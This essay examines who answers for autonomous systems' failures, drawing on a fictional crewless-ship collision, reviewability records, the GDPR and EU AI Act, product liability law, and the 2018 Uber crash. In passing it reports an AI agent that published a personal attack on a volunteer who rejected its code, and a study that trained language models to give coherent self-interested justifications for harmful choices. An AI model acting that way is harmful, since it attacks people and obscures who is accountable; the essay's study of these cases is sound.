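The paper admits that documented agendas and regular inspections can create an illusion of control. A forum could test for this by asking what the group leader has changed after inspections. The analysis also covers only cases where one person supervises one or more agents, but serious accidents usually involve several organisations.

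### A collision at sea

Porter and colleagues offer a method for such cases. They take the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and specify who is responsible, in what sense, and for what. An actor can be an AI system, a person or an institution. The senses are much the same as the four in the earthquake case, except that role responsibility includes a role's moral and legal duties as well as its tasks. An occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. Porter and colleagues mark machines' decisions, actions and omissions with an asterisk to distinguish them from human ones.

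Their example is a fictional crewless cargo ship that an operator steers from a control centre on shore. The operator sees that the ship is on course to collide with a crewed vessel. Before the operator can change the ship's course, the connection fails and the ship switches to autonomous mode.

The ship's collision-avoidance system combines data from cameras, lidar, radar and echo sounders. It is raining heavily, and salt covers the camera lenses because nobody has maintained them well enough. Developers trained the system's neural network to cope with poor images, but these are exceptionally poor, and it does not identify the other vessel in time. The ship keeps its course. The other vessel's crew expect it to follow the international rules for preventing collisions, and their tracking equipment shows its position, course and speed but not what it is going to do. By the time they realise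 it will not turn, they cannot get out of the way, and several of them die.

The ship could report that its camera images were bad and that it had not classified the obstacle. Porter and colleagues trace the collision to the parties that influenced those failures. They count anything that passes the NESS test as a cause and do not rank the causes. They then ask what duties each party had. The table lists the duties they assume and the questions each party would have to answer in its account.

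| Party | Duty | Questions for its account |
|---|---|---|
| Communications provider | Keep the ship connected to the shore | Were its hardware and service adequate? |
| Remote operator | Steer the ship clear of other vessels | What could the operator still do after the connection failed? |
| Ship's owner | Inspect and maintain the cameras | When did anyone last clean the lenses, and was that often enough? |
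| Ship's manufacturer | Install the equipment properly and approve the system only if it is safe | Why did it consider the system safe, and what did it tell the owner about maintenance? |
| Sensor manufacturer | Supply sensors suited to the sea | Did it allow for salt? |
| Developer of the collision-avoidance system | Design for foreseeable conditions | Did it consider heavy rain and badly degraded images? |

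A party that had a duty and contributed to the collision deserves blame only if it also meets the knowledge and freedom conditions for moral responsibility. The operator could not send a signal without a connection, so the operator is not morally responsible for failing to send one. But the operator might have been able to warn the other crew by raising an alarm. The original description of the accident mentions no alarm, and the possibility only comes up when someone asks what else the operator could have done. The owner could presumably have had the cameras cleaned and foreseen the danger of neglecting them. The manufacturer could have refused to approve the system, but it is harder to say whether it should have foreseen that the network's limits could lead to deaths.

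Legal liability may be decided differently. To win a negligence claim, the families would have to show that a party owed the crew a duty of care covering this kind of harm, and that its breach of that duty caused the deaths. Porter and colleagues note that tracing the network's failure back to a person or company may be extremely complicated. The families' lawyers may therefore prefer to sue over the cameras, in which case the party that pays may be the one whose conduct is easiest to explain.

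The person called to account is sometimes the one closest to the machine. Writers on AI call such people "liability sinks" when they absorb the legal consequences of a wider failure, and "moral crumple zones" when they absorb the blame. A common example is the safety driver in the 2018 Uber collision, who was the only one held criminally liable for it. Insisting on a human account could make this worse, because a forum looking for a person to answer will find the operator first.

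Porter and colleagues try to protect such people by testing whether each role is clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. A company that expects a driver to take over instantly from a self-driving car has assigned a task that people cannot perform, so the company should answer for it.

Their diagrams build on a 2024 paper by Philippa Ryan and several of the same colleagues, which used the phrase "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" to model role responsibility. Ryan and her colleagues applied their models to the Uber collision after the event. They also applied them in advance to a program that predicts complications of diabetes, to see who needed to do what to keep patients safe. A diagram drawn in advance can reveal, before it matters, that nobody holds a particular duty.

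The ship example is simpler than a real accident because its inventors could stipulate the facts and the duties. No neural network of this kind can classify every obstacle correctly, so the manufacturer must at some point decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. Porter and colleagues' method shows that the manufacturer has to account for this decision. Neither the method nor the example settles the hardest question about the manufacturer, which is what would make that account good enough.

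### The records that people would need

The owner, the manufacturer and the others can answer these questions only if somebody kept the evidence. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", a robot's equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store data from the robot's sensors and relevant information about its internal state. On the cargo ship, such a device could show when the connection failed, how poor the images were and what the network output in response, but it would not show why the lenses were dirty.

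*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) describes two proposals that cover more of the human role. One, Joshua Kroll's principle of traceability, requires that people can understand a system's outputs through how developers designed and built it. It calls for openness about the design process, results that others can reproduce, and tools such as structured logs. For the ship, this would include evidence of how the developer trained and tested the network on degraded images.

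Reviewability, which Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh proposed, treats automated decision-making as a process involving people as well as technology. The people involved record relevant information at every stage:

1. Commissioning: what problem the system is meant to solve and how it may affect people.
2. Model building: where the data came from, how the developers trained and tested the model, and who made the important decisions.
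3. Deployment: how the organisation uses and supports the system, and with what results.
4. Investigation: what internal and external audits found.

For the ship, commissioning records might show who decided that it could sail without a crew and rely on its own systems whenever the connection failed. That decision was made before a recorder on the ship could capture anything.

Cobbe and colleagues want people to record "contextually appropriate information", so someone has to judge beforehand what a forum will ask. For the ship, the record would include the cameras' cleaning schedule as well as the maintenance log. Organisations may also not want to keep evidence against themselves, which is one reason the law sometimes requires them to.

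### Whether explanations draw blame away from people

Lima and colleagues also warn that a system that explains its own decisions may attract blame that belongs to its designers. They focus on explanations that a system gives after a decision, and start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame is a response to the reasons behind someone's conduct. If a hiring program explains that it rejected an applicant because of a gap in her career, it seems to have acted for a reason, so she may regard the rejection as intentional and blame the program. Explanations can also make a system look more capable, and people tend to blame an agent more if they think it could have prevented the harm.

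People may also blame the applicant. When a bank tells an applicant what income would have secured a loan, as in Wachter and colleagues' example, the explanation seems to give him control over the result. If he then fails to earn more, people may think the outcome is entirely his fault, although he has no control over the model or the threshold. Lima and colleagues suspect that some designers will exploit such impressions. They borrow the term "agency laundering" for using an algorithm to distance oneself from a morally suspect action.

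There is good evidence that people blame machines, which is one step in this argument. In an earlier study, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha ran two experiments about bail decisions, with 200 participants each. Participants blamed AI systems and people to a similar degree for the same task and expected both to justify their decisions, but they assigned more forward-looking responsibility to the people. Lima and colleagues cite similar findings from medicine, self-driving vehicles and moral dilemmas.

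These experiments do not show that explanations increase the blame. Lima and colleagues observe that people blame AI systems whether or not the systems are explainable. To link explanations to blame, they rely on theories of blame and on related research, such as work on people's tendency to trust explanations too much. They describe no experiment that gave an explanation to only one of two groups and compared how much each group blamed the system and its designers.

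An experiment by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds (2006) came closer. They varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, participants blamed it more and blamed themselves and other participants less. When it explained itself, they blamed the other participants less, but not the robot. So an explanation relieved people of some blame, as Lima and colleagues would expect. But those people were fellow participants, and the result does not show that the blame moved to the robot. Whether explanations protect designers remains largely untested.

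Lima and colleagues recommend that developers ask whether a system needs to explain itself, prefer models that people can understand directly, and avoid explanations that emphasise the algorithm's role as an agent. S1 could easily follow the last recommendation. Instead of "I took the other route because I believed it was clear", it could report, "The route planner chose the other route because the mapping team's two-hour-old map showed no obstacle and the operator had ranked rescue above delivery." The second version contains the same facts and directs the operator's attention to people. If such wording reduced the effect that Lima and colleagues fear, that would be a reason to change how systems explain themselves rather than to stop them from doing so.

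### What people cannot explain without the machine

The cargo ship had no crew, and its operator had lost contact with it. The only onboard record of the minutes before the collision came from the ship's own systems. The group leader is in a similar position if she cannot remember, or never knew, what her agent wrote to hundreds of people. A person's account of what an autonomous system did therefore depends partly on what the system can supply.

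People who hold that only humans can give an account can accept this, since a flight recorder also supplies evidence without being accountable. The distinction between supplying evidence and giving an account becomes less clear once the forum has further questions. If investigators want to know why the ship did not slow down when it could not identify the obstacle, they may need a program that can search the ship's records and answer. Such a program would take part in the debating phase of accountability, as S1 does, although nobody could blame or punish it.

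Philosophers have also tried to design systems for this purpose. The University of Edinburgh's *Professor Shannon Vallor to be principal investigator*, an announcement from 2021, describes a 30-month project called "Making Systems Answer". The project set out to study the many ways people answer for their actions and to build some of them into autonomous systems through dialogue. This was meant to make the systems more answerable to the people who rely on them, while the people and organisations operating the systems also remained responsible. The announcement states these aims but does not show that such dialogue works.

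Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, suggest a more limited role for AI systems. They treat a system as a "proxy actor", meaning that a forum examines the reasons the system gives as if they were an actor's account, to trace those reasons back to the people who chose the system's training data and instructions. They present this as an auditing method and do not claim that the system is a moral agent.

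They tested the idea on three fairly small language models. They trained one version of each model further on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, trained another on inverted rules that favoured self-interest, and left a third unchanged. They then gave every version 100 dilemmas, such as what an administrator should do after discovering that favouritism had decided an appointment. Two researchers classified a sample of the models' reasons without knowing which version had produced them.

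Without extra training, LLaMA, one of the three models, cited safety rules in 40 per cent of the sampled answers and moral principles in another 40 per cent. After training on the inverted rules, it gave self-interested reasons, such as protecting a reputation, in 85 per cent. The shift was weaker in the second model, Qwen, and the third, Pixtral, often gave incoherent answers. The paper is inconsistent about which choices were harmful, since it introduces concealment as the safe option and later treats it as misconduct. The change in LLaMA's reasons does not depend on which choices are labelled harmful.

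Instructions had an equally large effect. When the researchers told LLaMA to uphold honesty and fairness, every version cited moral principles in all the sampled answers. When they gave it the opposite instruction, even the version without extra training gave self-interested reasons in 85 per cent of the answers. A forum that read one of these reasons could not tell whether to question the people who trained the model or the people who wrote its instructions. It would need records of both the training and the instructions, so the method depends on the kind of evidence that Kroll, and Cobbe and colleagues, want people to keep.

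The experiment also suggests a danger in treating a system's reasons as an account. In a separate test of 1,819 items, LLaMA trained on the inverted rules gave answers that were wrong but consistent with its stated rule in 63.4 per cent of cases, against 8.3 per cent for the version without extra training. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a forum can at least tell from a vague or contradictory justification that something is wrong. A coherent justification of a harmful act is harder to contest, and a forum may give it more authority than it deserves.

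### When there is nobody to ask

Requiring a person to answer for a system's conduct achieves little if no suitable person exists or can be found. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries. It calls this constitutive unaccountability, and compares being accountable to being a company director. Expertise alone does not make someone a director; the position exists only because institutions confer it on those they expect to be able to perform it. If an arrangement contains nobody who can justify the conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences, publishing more information about the system will not create such a person.

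They derived 20 conditions of this kind from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. Some concern the machine, such as its inability to suffer a sanction. One interviewee remarked that if a dog bites you, you sue its owner. Others concern the people responsible for the machine. An agent may create further agents faster than anyone can trace them, or the person who is formally responsible for a system may have no authority to intervene. That person could give a forum a full and honest account that reveals nothing about the decisions that mattered.

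Nguyen and colleagues turned the conditions into 20 questions, applied them to the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, and found 17 of the conditions there. Their evidence includes an incident in which an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Nobody could determine why it had done so, and its operator remained unidentified for more than a week. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mainly in discussions that linked directly to the agent's blog. His estimate is only one person's impression, but it fits the concern that a system's own account can distract people from whoever is behind it.

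"Impossible" is probably too strong for many of the 20 conditions. Nguyen and colleagues mean that accountability is impossible while the arrangement stays as it is, and several conditions, such as unclear regulations and the pursuit of profit, look like familiar obstacles that governments and companies could reduce. The assessment of OpenClaw also relies on three public sources. Even so, the case shows a weakness in the view that only people can give the account. An operator was responsible for the agent throughout that week, but the volunteer could not ask that person anything. A rule requiring every agent to display its operator's name would have helped him more than any explanation of how the agent worked. Instead, the software's default settings encouraged the agent to present itself as a person.

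## What courts and regulators require an explanation to show

Courts have to decide cases, so their procedures specify what each party must prove and disclose. Legislators in the EU and Britain have also written rules on explaining automated systems. These rules show which kinds of information lawmakers think a forum needs: the causes of what happened, the system's reasons, the duties that applied, or the people who had those duties.

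### What an injured person has to prove

Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, use the requirements of a lawsuit to work out what an explanation should show. They consider tort law, under which people claim compensation for harm that did not arise from a broken contract. In a tort case, an explanation is useful if it helps the claimant prove something the law requires, or helps the court check it.

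Someone harmed by an autonomous system will usually sue its producer or its user. If she sues the producer, she has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If she sues the user, she generally has to prove that the user was at fault or breached a duty, and that this caused the harm. Before she can sue either, she has to realise that an autonomous system was involved, which is obvious if a delivery robot runs over her foot but not if a program lowers her credit score.

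To prove a defect, the claimant might show that a sensor failed, or that the developers had not trained the system for the conditions it met. One accident may be weak evidence of either, so the court may want the whole fleet's failure rate. It also has to know how the producer marketed the system, because buyers can expect more of a car sold as self-driving than of one sold with instructions to watch the road. If the claimant sues the user, the court will ask when the user could rely on the system, what information they had for judging its decisions, and whether they could override it. In 2025, a Florida jury weighed the conduct of both Tesla and a driver who was using Autopilot, and divided responsibility for a fatal crash between them.

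Most of these questions combine a fact with a standard. The car's records may show that it warned the driver two seconds before the crash, but the court also needs to know how much warning a driver should get. Buiten and colleagues make a similar point about biased algorithms. Finding a flaw in the training data does not settle the legal question, which is whether the outcome violated someone's right not to be discriminated against.

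They also accept that a court can sometimes attribute liability without understanding in detail what happened inside the system. It may be enough to find out whether the producer marketed the product responsibly and tested it for the environment it was working in. They do not want producers to escape liability by saying that the system is artificial intelligence and nobody knows why it acted as it did. A producer should have to explain what it did to reduce the unpredictability, which it could do even if nobody understood the neural network.

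More controversially, they suggest that a claimant could have a stronger case that a product was defective if the producer had rejected a reasonable design that was easier to explain. A court would have to be careful with this argument when the opaque design was also the safer one, because accepting it might encourage producers to build cars that are easier to explain but have more accidents.

### Explanations that become evidence

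A court may also need what Buiten and colleagues call second-order explanations, which concern the explanations people received before or while the system operated. Suppose a car hands control back to its driver in fog and then hits a barrier. The car's records show that the driver did not steer. If the car had displayed "fog ahead, take over" ten seconds earlier, the driver may have breached a duty. If it had only beeped, and the manual used the same beep for low tyre pressure, the producer may be at fault.

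An investigator would also want to compare what the producer told a certification body with what the car did. For example, a regulator may have approved the car because the company said it would slow down in fog. The IEEE's transparency standard for autonomous systems similarly emphasises records of the development process for people involved in litigation.

Second-order explanations fit the view that an account should be organised by responsibilities, because they help establish what each person could reasonably have been expected to do. They also show that an explanation can be part of the wrongdoing. If a car's display shows the road as clear when the sensors are blocked, the driver has an excuse and the court has reason to question whoever designed the display.

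Buiten and colleagues derive these needs from the legal elements of a claim. They did not observe trials or test explanations on judges, so their paper shows what a court would have to find out, but not which form of explanation would help it most.

### A credit score and a €10 phone contract

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. If a company uses the exception for contracts or for consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disagreed for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

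In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on the case of CK, a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone company turned her down because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains why the agency, and not only the phone company, could owe her an explanation. The CJEU had held in an earlier case, SCHUFA, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

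Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court held in 2019 that this information was insufficient, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and a Viennese court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert said it should disclose her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

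The expert's list was a demand for technical transparency. The CJEU instead held that the company must explain concisely and intelligibly the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement. The Viennese court could, however, find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed for loan decisions.

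The CJEU derived this requirement from the right to contest a decision, which people cannot use properly unless they understand what led to the decision. A company must explain the decision even if the calculation was complex. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases.

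The words "actually applied" matter because the decision went against CK even though the score she received was favourable. The Viennese court saw clear indications that the company's information was untrue. The CJEU held that if the real assessment differed from the one CK received, the company must explain the difference. A plausible description of some other procedure is not enough. But the CJEU did not say that CK must receive everything she would need to check the explanation herself, so she may have to depend on an authority or a court to check it.

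If the company told CK that she would have passed with a different address, she would know a cause of the refusal but not whether the company was allowed to use her address, who had decided to use it, or whether anyone had checked the effects of using it. A lawyer could tell her the legal rule, but the other facts would have to come from the data protection authority, which can demand all the information it needs for its work. The GDPR gives the affected person mainly a causal explanation and leaves much of the inquiry into the company's conduct to a body with more power to investigate.

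### A right to explanation with little to apply to yet

People make many important decisions with the help of an automated system. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers some of these. If a decision that relies on certain high-risk systems significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer, the organisation using the system, for an explanation. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

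Hiring and credit scoring are on the list of high-risk uses. In Baum and colleagues' example, April could therefore ask the company that rejected her how the ranking affected Herbert's decision. The company would have to describe a procedure that included both the system and Herbert. In a good answer, it would say whether Herbert saw the ranking before forming his own view and whether he had the authority to depart from it. Otherwise, April could not tell what part the system had played. The wording does not clearly require the company to give the system's reasons for ranking her last, to name Herbert, or to say what he had a duty to check.

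Article 86 would be of little help to someone hit by a driverless car. It covers decisions that an organisation makes about a person, and *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that the article excludes safety components used in road traffic and other critical infrastructure.

April might also have to wait. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. It kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026, which covers Article 86. But the rules that classify systems such as April's as high-risk will apply only from 2 December 2027. If a system is already on the market by then, the Act will generally bind the companies that supply and use it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any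 case. On the most natural reading, the right to an explanation has existed since August 2026, but hardly any company has to honour it yet.

The Act's logging duties depend on the same dates. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act specifies in detail what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

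People who insist on human accounts would want a record like the last of these items. The Act sets no comparable minimum for hiring or credit systems, so their logs could comply without showing who approved a decision or what that person had to check first.

Robots such as S1 will probably come under different rules. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery out of most of the AI Act and told the Commission to add corresponding requirements, including logging, to the EU's machinery regulation. Those requirements are due to apply by 2 August 2028. Cars were already mainly subject to their own approval rules.

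### When the manufacturer has to produce the evidence

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the new Product Liability Directive, covers physical accidents more directly. It makes manufacturers liable for death, injury and some other damage that defective products cause, even if the manufacturers were not careless, and it counts software as a product. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 specifies that it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, so courts will apply both for years.

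A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court decides this by considering the product's instructions, its foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning, and other circumstances. The court therefore uses duties as a standard for the product, and does not have to decide which engineer failed to meet a duty or what a car's software represented as true.

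Suppose a driverless car sold in 2027 hits a cyclist on a clear day. She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive helps her in several steps:

1. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be proportionate and must take trade secrets into account.
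2. The court can require the manufacturer to present this evidence in an easily understandable way, if that is proportionate.
3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the car was defective. It also does so if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances caused the damage.
4. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.
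5. If the cyclist still faces excessive difficulties, for example because the software is so complex, the court must presume whatever she cannot prove, provided she shows that it is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but in practice it will need a good explanation of the accident more than the cyclist does. If the car's design is too opaque for anyone to explain why it failed to brake, the court may presume a defect, and the manufacturer will bear the loss.

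Courts have allowed some claims to succeed without an exact explanation. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes the 2015 Boston Scientific case, in which the CJEU held that a pacemaker could count as defective because it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate. The patient did not have to prove that the particular device was faulty. Fleet statistics on driverless cars could similarly support a claim without an account of the individual car's reasoning.

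A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Member states may keep or introduce rules that exclude this defence for certain products. Even where the defence is available, a company that did not understand its own neural network would have to show that nobody could have discovered the defect, not merely that its own staff had failed to find it. The defence is therefore different from the excuse that Buiten and colleagues want courts to reject.

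The directive also reduces the problem of many hands for the injured person. If several companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can argue later about who should pay. A third party's contribution to the accident does not reduce her compensation. If she cannot identify a liable company in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable itself. These rules give her somebody to sue, which the volunteer whom the OpenClaw agent attacked did not have. The directive would not have helped him, because it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity and does not cover damage to reputation.

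The cyclist may find that the evidence no longer exists. She has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company liable for it. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems would be far too short for her. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose only evidence it still has, and the directive does not say whether the court should presume a defect when the manufacturer has deleted the records.

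### The fault rules that the EU abandoned

The Product Liability Directive does not cover claims against a careless user, such as a company that sent out a robot without cleaning its cameras. In 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help with such claims. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims for damage caused by AI systems. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a duty of care, a court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to the system's output.

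In the collision at sea, the families might prove that the owner had neglected the cameras, yet be unable to prove that the neural network would have recognised the other vessel if the lenses had been clean. The proposal's presumption would have addressed this serious difficulty by requiring the owner to show that the neglect made no difference.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year. LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025) was discussing the effects of the withdrawal by March. Claims based on fault remain subject to national law, which varies by country. EU law therefore gives claimants the least help with explanations in fault-based cases, where the court most needs to know who had which duty and whether they fulfilled it.

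### British rules on who must answer

British guidance comes closer to an explanation of responsibilities. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020. It describes six types of explanation. A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision in accessible terms, and others cover data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact.

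The remaining type, the responsibility explanation, identifies who was involved in developing, managing and using the system, and whom to contact for a human review of the decision. If an organisation bought its system from a supplier, the explanation should also cover the supplier's role. CK could have used one to find somebody at the credit agency with the authority to review her case again.

However, naming the people involved in each stage does not show what they had to do or whether they did it. A bank could truthfully report that its data science team tested a lending model without mentioning that the team never tested it for racial bias. The fairness and safety explanations partly fill this gap by describing the steps an organisation took to avoid biased or unreliable results. The organisation would have to combine them with the responsibility explanation to show who carried out each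 step.

The guidance also has little legal force because it is not a statutory code, and organisations can comply with data protection law in other ways. After the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the British rules on automated decisions, the ICO marked the guidance as under review. The Act allows more such decisions but still requires organisations to inform people about them and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British courts may consider the CJEU's ruling on CK's case but do not have to follow it.

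Parliament decided in advance who must answer for self-driving cars in Great Britain when it passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Every authorised self-driving car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which will usually be the manufacturer or software developer and is responsible for making sure the car continues to drive safely and legally. Ministers must set out safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025 the government said it planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

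The person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The immunity ends if the car asks the person to take over and enough time has passed. The conditions for authorising the car must ensure that people can notice this request and have time to respond. The Act protects the user-in-charge from becoming a moral crumple zone, and makes the car's warnings a second-order explanation that a court would have to examine.

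Authorisation under the Act can also require a company to collect data and share it with the authorities, who can demand more when they investigate. A company commits a crime if it gives false information about a car's safety or withholds relevant information, and the offence is aggravated if this leads to death or serious injury. The company must nominate an individual to be responsible for the information, who may also face prosecution. That person is answerable for the honesty of the company's account, but not for every decision behind an accident.

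An injured pedestrian may need very little of this information. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victims. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was liable, so the insurer will want to know whether the software was at fault.

### What the law supports

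The rules place the duty to explain on people and organisations, never on the system. To that extent, they support the view that only people can give the explanation, but they differ considerably on what it must contain.

| Rule | Causes | The system's reasons | Duties | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Which data the company used, and how they affected the result | Only the principles it applied | Not required | The company that must explain |
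| AI Act, Article 86 | Main elements of the decision | Unclear | Not required | The deployer; the role of its staff is unclear |
| AI Act, logging | Recorded events | Not required | Not required | Who verified a biometric match |
| Product Liability Directive | Proved or presumed | Not required | Expected safety of the product | The liable companies |
| ICO and Turing guidance | Data behind the decision | The rationale | Steps taken on fairness and safety | Those involved, and a contact for review |
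| Automated Vehicles Act | Data that the authorities demand | Not required | Safe and legal driving | The authorised entity and a nominated individual |

A requirement to show the system's reasons has the least legal support. The CJEU refers to the reasons for a decision, but a company can state these by explaining how it processed someone's data, without attributing beliefs or goals to its program. A court deciding whether a doctor should have rejected a system's advice may still need to see the system's reasons, because the doctor's fault depends on what the doctor could have seen.

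The table also gives some support to the view that a causal explanation is enough, since the standards mostly come from the law. But a claimant learns about case-specific duties, such as a schedule for cleaning cameras, through disclosure, contracts and witnesses. The records therefore need to include these duties even when no rule requires the explanation to state them.

Courts will have to decide how simple an explanation can be before it stops describing the procedure "actually applied". A bank might explain a neural network's decision using a simpler model that imitates the network. The explanation would be concise and intelligible, as the CJEU requires, but it might not name the factors the network used in the applicant's case. A strict court would reject the explanation unless the bank could show that it was accurate for that applicant, while a lenient court might accept it because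 it helped her contest the decision.

National courts will also have to decide what counts as disclosing evidence under the Product Liability Directive. If a manufacturer handed the cyclist millions of lines of sensor data, it could claim to have withheld nothing. The court could order it to present the data more clearly, but the directive does not specify whether data that remain unintelligible count as a failure to disclose. If they do, the court will presume a defect immediately. Otherwise, she will have to show that a defect is likely before the court can presume one because of the complexity of the evidence.

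## What three investigations needed before responsibility could be assigned

A company can disclose everything its system recorded and still leave a court unsure who failed to do what. Few incidents involving autonomous systems have had a thorough public investigation, so it is hard to say how often this happens. Three exceptions are a fatal collision with an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, a fatal crash in Florida in 2019 that led to a lawsuit against Tesla, and an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Both cars recorded sensor data and their own actions. OpenAI's agents also wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so their case shows what a system's stated reasons can add to such records.

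### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was on the second lap of a test route in Tempe, Arizona. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour, and she died. An Uber operator was sitting in the driver's seat.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table combines its figures with those in *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article about the crash.

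| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected the woman |
| 1.5 | She was partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around her as if she were a stationary object |
| Between 1.5 and 1.2 | The system identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan |
| About 1 | The operator looked back at the road |
| About 0.2 | The system alerted the operator that it was slowing down |
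| 0.02 | The operator began to steer left |

The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour and detected the woman in good time, when it was 5.6 seconds, or about 110 metres, away from her. It kept tracking her but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to *Blind Spot*, the software reset its tracking each time it changed her classification, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's path.

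The car could not answer questions, but its last plan contains something close to a motivating reason. It planned to steer around her because it represented her as stationary. Like S1's belief that its route was clear, this mistake is a reason to look at the people who built and tested the system. It does not show that they did anything wrong, since engineers test experimental systems partly to find such mistakes. The NTSB accepted that a system under development would sometimes fail, and held that the danger to the public therefore depended on what Uber had put in place for those failures.

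Uber had few safeguards apart from the operator. By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, its braking could no longer prevent it. The design then ruled out emergency braking, even to soften the impact, and left the response to the operator. *Blind Spot* reports that Uber's developers had disabled emergency manoeuvres because they were erratic. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its system was driving. According to Streetsblog USA, company officials said that Volvo had designed the braking for a human driver and that it was incompatible with Uber's system at the time. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

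The log can show that the car did not brake hard, but not who chose this design or why. The developers had a reasonable motive, because a test car that brakes hard for obstacles that aren't there is also dangerous. But their choice left the operator's attention as the last safeguard, so a forum needs to know what Uber did to keep the operator attentive.

The operator's job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. She also had to check diagnostic messages on a screen in the centre of the dashboard and mark events for later review. The car's inward-facing camera recorded her looking for a long time towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video on the phone. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact.

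This evidence counts against the operator, but the NTSB also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. It found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or developed effective measures against it. As Fortune reported, the test unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, and less than five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Investigators could learn about that decision only from Uber's records and staff. Porter and colleagues' test for whether a role is achievable also applies, since Uber expected one person to stay alert through repeated laps of the same route while checking a screen.

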